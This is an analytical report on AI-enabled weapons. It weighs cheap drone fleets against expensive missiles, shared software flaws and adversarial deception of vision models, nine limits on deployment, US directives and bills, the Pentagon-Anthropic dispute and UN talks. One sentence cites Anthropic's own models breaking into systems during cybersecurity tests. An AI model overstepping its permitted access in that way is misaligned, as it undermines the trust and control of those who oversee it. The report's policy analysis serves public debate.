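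Warhead size matters more. Jacobs, in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*, writes that LUCAS carries 20 to 40 pounds. A Tomahawk carries about 1,000 pounds. An army gets about 16 drone hits for the price of one successful missile strike. One hit may be enough to wreck a radar antenna, but a concrete bunker might survive all 16. "Success" therefore has to mean destroying the target, not just hitting it, and for some targets the cheap drone's probability of success is close to zero.

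A military has reason to keep buying both cheap weapons and highly assured ones. In August 2026 the US Navy signed a $22.9 billion contract to build and modernize more than 7,000 Tomahawks over seven years. In *High-Low Mix*, Hoffmann (2026) defends the purchase and expects arsenals to combine high-end missiles, low-cost missiles and long-range drones.

### What a wrong strike adds

A miss wastes a drone, but a strike on the wrong target can kill civilians. If 1% of launches hit the wrong target, 10,000 launches result in 100 wrong strikes.

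Buying cheaper weapons leads to more wrong strikes because the same budget buys more weapons. The $550 million that buys 10,000 drones would buy 275 cruise missiles at $2 million each. If both hit the wrong target 1% of the time, the drones would make 100 wrong strikes and the missiles about three. The drones would also achieve 4,000 successes, compared with about 250 for the missiles. For every 100 successes, the drones would make 2.5 wrong strikes and the missiles 1.1, because the drones need more launches for each success.

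A higher price does not guarantee a lower error rate. The cruise missiles that hit the school in Minab apparently went where their users had sent them. Much of a missile's price pays for its range, its warhead and its ability to reach the coordinates it is given, none of which helps if those coordinates are for a school. A cheap drone aimed at fixed coordinates also depends on the target list, although its smaller warhead would usually do less harm. A drone that recognizes targets for itself can also misidentify them.

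### When every copy has the same flaw

An army can make up for ordinary misses by launching more drones, because another drone may succeed where the first failed. This doesn't work for a flaw in software that they all share. Let *c* be the chance that such a flaw disables every drone, and *p* the chance that a drone hits if there is no such flaw. With *n* drones, the chance of at least one hit is

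(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table uses a *p* of 40%.

| Drones launched | No shared flaw | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% |
| 5 | 92% | 88% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Buying more than about ten drones hardly improves the odds. Adding a second type with independently written software would help far more, because if each type has a 5% chance of a disabling flaw, the chance that both do is only 0.25%. But the army would have to test and supply two types of drone and train crews for both.

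Using several factories does not protect against shared software flaws. Because the US government owns the LUCAS design, it has chosen five manufacturers, each due to build about 300 a month, Jacobs reports. A fire at one plant would stop only a fifth of production, but if all five install the same software, they also install the same flaws. The Pentagon's drone-buying office uses shared "modular software baselines", according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. Once engineers find a fault in shared code, they can repair it everywhere at once.

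Opponents have more reason to look for flaws in a large fleet. Finding a way to deceive a drone's vision model takes about as much work whether the army owns 100 drones or 10,000, but success would neutralize $5.5 million worth of drones in the smaller fleet and $550 million worth in the larger one. The 5% in the table would therefore probably rise as the fleet grew. Expensive missiles share software too, so a single flaw could also affect a whole small fleet, but opponents recover fewer intact copies to study.

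### Replicator and its successors

Replicator, the Pentagon's first attempt to amass large numbers of cheap weapons, had fielded hundreds of systems rather than thousands by its August 2025 deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon diverted $300 million to the program in fiscal 2023, received $200 million for it in 2024 and requested another $500 million for 2025. The exact number of systems is classified, so nobody outside the government can calculate the cost per drone.

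Unreliability was one reason for the shortfall. DroneXL (2025), summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that several of the chosen drones repeatedly failed in tests. The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the first systems met the needs of US forces in the Pacific, but the whole evaluation is classified. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys such systems.

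The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator. It received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for 2027, almost 240 times as much, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that only $16.9 billion of the request would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones and $13.5 billion to supplying forces under attack. As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed the budget.

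The Pentagon is now reorganizing again, folding DAWG into a new task force, and wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Deliveries have sped up, though less than the Pentagon's total implies. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to US Central Command in 2026 at a cost of about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, over 1,300 were attack drones and over 100 were unmanned boats and submarines. The announcement included no failure rates.

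The Drone Dominance Program ordered 22,320 small attack drones from 11 companies after a competition that ended in March 2026, with delivery due within four and a half months. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that after more than five months the program had received 13,440 drones, or 60%, and only three companies had finished delivering. Some of those drones were still awaiting inspection. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the US ban on Chinese components. Having 11 suppliers gave little protection against the delay because they were all looking for the same parts.

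The programme expects to have ordered about 200,000 drones by February 2027. Ukraine makes that many in about 12 days, according to Dünya's *Pentagon'un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı*.

### The case against waiting

Time spent on assurance delays new weapons, and troops meanwhile have to fight with what they already have. Even a thoroughly tested missile is no use to them once stocks run out. *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that the United States fired at least 850 Tomahawks in just over a month of war with Iran. Congress had paid for 58 in fiscal 2026, and at that rate replacing the missiles fired would take more than 14 years. Each one takes at least a year to build, according to a CSIS estimate in Hindustan Times' *How the Pentagon Plans to Fix Its Pricey Missile Problem*.

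Soldiers can also die because a weapon is delayed. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that a drone could hold a front-line position in place of a soldier. If such drones would prevent five soldiers' deaths a week, delaying them for six more months of tests would lead to about 130 deaths. To decide fairly, planners have to weigh those deaths against the ones the tests would prevent.

Waiting may not produce a better weapon, because opponents adapt in the meantime. Brovdi, the Ukrainian drone commander, says new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the army has finished buying it (quoted in Ryan, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*).

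LUCAS is the best American example of what rapid development can achieve. Officials chose it for Replicator over more mature systems while it was still a mock-up, and it first saw combat in February 2026. Senior defence officials told the Wall Street Journal that its strikes on Iranian weapons plants and air defences contributed to an 83% fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war. Other weapons hit Iran in the same weeks, so nobody can tell how much of the fall LUCAS caused. LUCAS is also one success from a programme in which other drones repeatedly failed their tests.

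The argument is weaker in peacetime. General C.Q. Brown, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked in June 2026 whether cheap weapons that an army stockpiles today will still be useful "five years from now, or five weeks from now" (The Cipher Brief). He wants weapons whose parts and software the army can keep changing, and factories that can quickly increase production. If he is right, the fear of delay justifies preparing production lines more than it justifies stockpiling untested drones.

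### The case against skipping checks

In a June 2026 review that The Cipher Brief quotes, GAO criticized the Pentagon's habit of "starting fast", in which officials award large development contracts before they understand what a weapon will need. They then count the money spent as progress. Leading commercial companies instead develop a product in small steps, invest more as it proves itself, and finish fast. The F-35 fits the pattern GAO describes. It completed its original development programme more than a decade late and $250 billion over the original plan, though skipped software checks explain only part of that.

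GAO thinks speed and care are compatible. The subtitle of its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is "Requiring Mature Technologies Could Enable Shift to Rapid Delivery".

Mass production makes faults more expensive to fix when they are found late. BlackSea was building dozens of drone boats a month when the Navy's tests went wrong in 2025. At 30 a month, a fault that engineers find six months late is already in 180 boats and may have led to deaths. Engineers can fix software with an update, if the boats can receive one, but a faulty part requires a recall.

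The best reply to the case for haste is that assurance costs less per weapon as the fleet grows. In the earlier example of a weapon with a million lines of code, building the critical 5% to a high standard added $42.5 million. That is $425,000 each for 100 missiles, but $4,250 each for 10,000 drones, or less than 8% of the price of a $55,000 LUCAS. The choice between cheap weapons and assured ones is therefore partly false, at least for written code, because designers can save money on each drone's engine and airframe and still pay once for arming logic that works.

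Assurance costs more for learned components, because engineers have to repeat much of the work after each retraining. Better sensors and backup parts also raise the price of every weapon. In these cases, an army does have to choose between quality and numbers.

The Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems it buys in quantity and which it drops. The two leaders of its drone effort described this plan in an October 2026 letter, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Like short trials, this approach will identify drones that often miss their targets much sooner than it identifies drones that occasionally attack an ambulance.

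### Where cheap mass makes sense

An air-defence radar on a remote hill is close to the ideal target for cheap weapons. Its position is known, its signals distinguish it from civilian equipment, and a small warhead can disable it. Jensen describes $100,000 drones destroying radars worth millions. Drones that miss may still be useful if the defenders spend interceptors on them.

Defence against drones is another good use for cheap weapons, and most of the 2026 deliveries to Central Command were for this. As with Iron Dome, a false alarm usually wastes only an interceptor, unless friendly aircraft are nearby.

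Warships are difficult targets for slow, cheap drones because they move. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the US Army is planning to use LUCAS against targets such as enemy warships. The drone's 40-pound warhead is unlikely to sink a warship, but it could destroy a radar on deck. At about 100 kilometres an hour, however, the drone needs six hours to fly 600 kilometres, and a ship making 20 knots moves about 220 kilometres in that time. Somebody has to send the drone new positions, or it has to find the ship itself. Letting it search may be acceptable in an empty stretch of ocean, but in a strait full of merchant ships its users would need far better evidence that it can tell them from warships.

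Large numbers of cheap weapons are a bad choice for attacking a truck in city traffic or a headquarters on one floor of an apartment block. Launching more of them adds wrong strikes along with successes, and no number of them can make up for a model that cannot recognize the target. An army that has to attack such targets would do better to spend the money on sensors, recent intelligence and people with time to check the target.

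## What limits on deployment follow, and who sets them?

The failures described so far call for nine limits on how armed forces use AI-enabled weapons. In the United States, the Pentagon sets most of these limits for itself, and its 2026 policies aim mainly to speed up approval. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules.

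### Nine limits and what they cost

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Cost in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target, such as only armoured vehicles | The model mistakes a civilian object for a target | Fighters in pick-up trucks escape attack |
| Area | The weapon strays beyond the ground its commander assessed | Targets escape by crossing the boundary |
| Duration | The scene changes after launch | Less time to search, so more launches |
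| Number of attacks | A fault repeats | The weapon may stop during a massed attack |
| No civilians nearby | Rare targets make most alerts false | Rules out most towns |
| Human approval of each attack | The machine makes a mistake that a person could notice | Needs time, staff and a working link |
| Self-deactivation | The weapon continues after a fault or a lost link | A jammer can stop the attack |
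| Isolation from networks | An opponent takes over the weapon | Nobody can recall or redirect it |
| New tests after updates | Retraining breaks something that worked | Delay while the opponent changes its camouflage |

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A runtime monitor can enforce a time limit or a maximum number of attacks. Restricting attacks to armoured vehicles is harder to enforce, because the restriction relies on the same model that may misidentify the target. Limits on target type are easier to enforce when a separate, simpler sensor can confirm the model's identification, such as a receiver that detects whether a radar is transmitting.

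A time limit does less than it seems to. Suppose an armed drone patrols a road that carries six civilian trucks an hour, and its model mistakes 1% of them for armoured vehicles. The expected number of wrong attacks is

trucks per hour × hours × chance of a mistake

or 0.12 in a two-hour patrol and 1.44 in a day. If an enemy vehicle passes every four hours and the drone always recognizes it, the two patrols lead to 0.5 and 6 correct attacks. Both make about one wrong attack for every four correct ones. A commander who wanted to destroy six vehicles would need twelve short patrols, which would make as many mistakes as one long one.

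The short patrol helps mainly because the commander's knowledge of the road stays current. If refugees start using the road in the fifth hour, the drone has already left. Choosing the right two hours matters more than keeping the patrol short. Suppose civilian traffic falls to one truck every two hours at night, while enemy traffic stays the same. A night patrol then makes one wrong attack for every 50 correct ones. But an opponent who works out when the drone flies can start moving by day, among civilian trucks.

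A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw, though it doesn't improve this ratio either. Each one-way drone can attack only once, so their cap has to cover the whole fleet. If an army pauses after every 20 launches to check what the drones hit, a flaw in their shared software can cause at most 20 wrong attacks before someone has a chance to notice. But the pause also gives the opponent time to recover.

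A requirement for human approval limits armies most when a weapon's link is jammed, which is when they most want autonomy, because the operator can no longer approve a strike. An army can reduce this problem by having a person choose the target before the link fails, as Ukrainian pilots do.

Retesting after updates works only if the model stays fixed between them, but some AI systems keep learning from new data after deployment. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification of such a weapon may lose its value once the weapon meets conditions its tests did not include. An opponent could also use deception to influence what the weapon learns. The simplest remedy is to freeze the model during operations and approve each new version separately. The article gives no example of a weapon that already learns in battle, so armies could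 adopt this rule now and lose little.

### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, already contains several of these limits, including those on time and area. It requires developers to protect a weapon against tampering and cyber-attack, and to give operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers must examine the weapon under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and check after later changes that critical safety features still work.

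The directive does not cap the number of attacks, ban use near civilians or require a person to approve each attack. It calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate, and it leaves "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" as a goal for research. A single maximum would make little sense for both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts trucks, but without any maximum, officials can accept different levels of risk for similar weapons.

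The senior review that most autonomous weapons need involves three people at each stage. Before formal development, they are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review, though not from testing:

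- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, on the same condition
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the most important for AI. It covers drones with terminal guidance, so the three officials do not have to examine the learned models that steer those drones. For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

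Senior officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. This wording is hard to apply to retraining. An army that retrains a model every four weeks produces 13 versions a year. If every version counted as substantially different, the officials would have to conduct 26 reviews a year, one before developing each version and one before fielding it.

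If no retrained version counted as a change that needed new approval, many small changes could add up to a large one. Suppose each retraining changes the label on 2% of a fixed set of test pictures. After 13 rounds, up to 26% of the labels could differ from the approved model's. Testers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the approved one instead of the previous one.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. The Pentagon must tell Congress more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it must report to the defence committees each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has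 approved and deployed, and notify them within 30 days if it changes the directive.

The Pentagon's directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, but the Pentagon's own account of it is confusing. It told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may be true of every case so far.

The directive also leaves out software that only advises. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring programs like the Maven Smart System under the same testing rules as the missiles they help to direct. The idea is attractive after the strike on the school in Minab because testers would have to examine how officers use the software under pressure. But the category would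 be hard to limit, since maps and intelligence databases also influence which targets commanders choose.

### Faster approval in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. According to GAO, the strategy directs the department to use AI models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech the same month, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports.

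Hegseth's claim is plausible for equipment that jams drones over a military base, where a delay leaves the base exposed and a mistake usually does little harm. It is much less plausible for software that proposes targets in a town. Nobody has published figures for either risk.

The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 is more cautious than its best-known passage, which foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor them. According to NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". But it warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds them responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. The Pentagon has not released the document, so most of the people it affects cannot read it.

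In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires their AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended conditions. Robustness is much harder to show in an open-ended environment. The memorandum sets no failure rate for either.

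In a memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026 without a published update. The White House also called for standard methods of testing national security AI and for a dedicated AI test range, if Congress provides the money. These could improve reliability more than new wording in the directive, since testers currently lack methods and capacity.

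On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approval while others finish the documents. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version, dated 5 November, that tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

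Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because an organization that records only accidents will tend to be too cautious. But officials who have to justify each refusal to their superiors have a reason to approve doubtful requests. Recording the harm from approved weapons just as carefully would balance this pressure.

The memorandum's scope is narrow. It does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. The military services may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change creates a new risk. Defence against drones is also one of the safest areas in which to relax approvals. An attack drone that searches for trucks would need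 a stricter process.

### How closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance

GAO's October 2026 review examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is supposed to turn general principles into tests, tools and training. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the programme's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The programme's council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that gap.

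KJZZ reports that four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the programme's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. That is worrying if any of those three projects is a weapon, because the directive requires monitoring to identify when a weapon needs new tests because it or its surroundings have changed.

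Ten projects are too few to say how common these gaps are. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fill the staffing gap and define the council's duties, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

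Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He is mostly right, since a weapon that mistakes trucks for tanks wastes ammunition as well as killing civilians. But the two goals can conflict when a commander wants to use a weapon before testing is complete.

### What Congress may add

A law could turn the directive's rules into requirements that a defence secretary cannot withdraw. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes such rules in the 2027 defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and require the weapon to record how it selected its targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

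The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This provision would probably do more than any other in the bill to answer the open questions about reliability, because nobody outside the military can now calculate how often these weapons fail. But the bill would add to the operational test office's work in a year when, according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The House version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon.

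Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is stricter. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that a human operator had already selected. This would permit the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones use under jamming but prohibit drones from searching for their own targets.

As written, the rule would prevent an uncrewed boat that lost its link from shooting down an incoming missile, because no operator would have selected that missile beforehand. An exception for defence against missiles and drones, like the one in the directive's review rules, would solve this without allowing the boat to search for people or vehicles to attack.

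Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. The defence bill faced "an uncertain and politically complicated future", according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control of the committees in January. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its rules for autonomous weapons, so those rules have a good chance of returning if they fail this year.

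The committee also wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that this command would have its own authority to conduct operational tests. Testers who work beside the troops could respond faster to changes in enemy jamming. But they would report to a commander whose job is to field these weapons, which makes an independent test office more important.

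### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also impose limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical for national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon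 on reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

The statement includes no failure rates. It concerns large general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a small vision model that only has to keep a truck in the centre of a picture. The break-ins by Anthropic's own models during cybersecurity tests support the caution for the large models.

The Pentagon's main objection was about who would decide how AI could be used. It held that human operators and their chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials worried that Anthropic might try to limit uses it disapproved of. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute concerned future uses.

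On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on two different laws. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's action while the case continued.

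The courts later reached opposite conclusions on the two designations. In August, the California court ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Its majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

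None of these rulings settles whether the models are reliable enough. The Pentagon has a fair point about control, since a supplier that could switch off software during a battle would endanger the troops who depend on it. The June memorandum therefore forbids arrangements that let a company disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's approval. But a company does not create that danger by refusing, before the contract begins, to sell its product for a particular use. The military then has to look elsewhere, so one company's refusal limits deployment only if its competitors also refuse.

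### Rules outside the United States

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its rules for all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons, in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI, and project teams must manage legal, safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", so its effect depends on who interprets it.

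The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would keep these weapons away from civilians and require a human who can supervise them and switch them off in time.

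These proposals match much of the list at the start of this section, although the Red Cross based them on law and ethics as well as engineering. They would still allow a ship's gun to shoot down missiles, but would make it illegal to use a drone that searches a town for fighters, however accurate it was.

Some weapons may already operate outside any such limits. Homeland Security News Wire relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim, reported in June 2026, that ten drones without a communications link had identified and attacked Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it was fully autonomous. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it struck, but it doesn't show whether the software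 chose the victims or flew to a place someone had selected before launch.

After 13 years of talks, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin work on international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

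Campaigners, including the Stop Killer Robots coalition, want a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and described them as "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with such a treaty, because a software change can allow a drone that previously needed human approval to attack without it. Records of how a weapon selected its targets would help, but only if governments let outsiders see them.

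Cummings prefers rigorous testing to outright bans because AI has so many civilian uses. This is a strong argument against banning the technology, since a model that recognizes trucks is also useful on motorways, but a weaker one against banning particular uses. States can prohibit soldiers from driving trucks into crowds even though trucks are common and legal. Testing and restrictions also depend on each other, because testers can support a claim about a weapon only under stated conditions, which someone has to enforce.

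### Would better machines still need limits?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire until it is certain. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the war in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

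Arkin also thought that machines would avoid people's tendency to see what they expect, which may have contributed to the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. This part of his argument now looks weaker, because learned models make similar errors, such as treating mud as a sign of a tank. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the rules did not permit. Like a runtime monitor, it could apply the rules correctly only if the weapon had identified the target correctly.

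Arkin's comparison between a weapon and the soldiers or older weapons it would replace is still the right way to judge error rates, although armed forces have not published the rates needed to make it. A weapon that makes some mistakes may be better than what it would replace. But Arkin was describing what machines might do, and he supported a moratorium on their use until they could do it.

An argument for limits that rests only on machines' present errors will fail if machines become better than soldiers at identifying targets. In its statement, Anthropic leaves room for this by limiting its claim about reliability to "today". AI systems are improving quickly, so anyone who wants permanent limits needs reasons that do not depend on the current error rate.

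Several of the nine limits have such reasons. Suppose people attack the wrong target in 2% of attacks and a future machine does so in only 0.5%. Over 10,000 attacks, people would make 200 mistakes and the machine 50. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a hidden flaw, or an opponent who discovers one, directs every attack at the wrong target, the machine's expected number of mistakes rises to about 60. That is still far below 200, but the worst case is 10,000. If the army pauses after every 100 attacks to check the results, it can stop such a failure after about 100 mistakes.

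A cap on attacks would remain useful even for a machine four times as accurate as a person. So would isolation from networks, because accuracy doesn't prevent a takeover. The machine would still need new tests after updates to check that it had remained more accurate. Human approval of every attack is harder to defend on grounds of reliability. If the machine is more accurate than its supervisor and the supervisor has no extra information, the supervisor may overrule more correct decisions than wrong ones.

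Many campaigners would keep human approval even if machines became more reliable. They argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, because it cannot understand what it is doing or answer for it. As machines improved, however, insisting on human decisions could mean accepting more civilian deaths. Some people would accept those deaths for the sake of dignity, while Arkin's argument implies that the lives matter more.

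The US government says commanders remain responsible whatever the machine does. That is reasonable if they can predict roughly how the weapon will behave. A commander who sends a well-tested drone into a valley that scouts checked an hour ago can fairly be held responsible for the result. But if the same drone attacks a wedding because of a flaw that no test could have revealed, blaming the commander does little for the victims and will not stop the next drone from doing the same.
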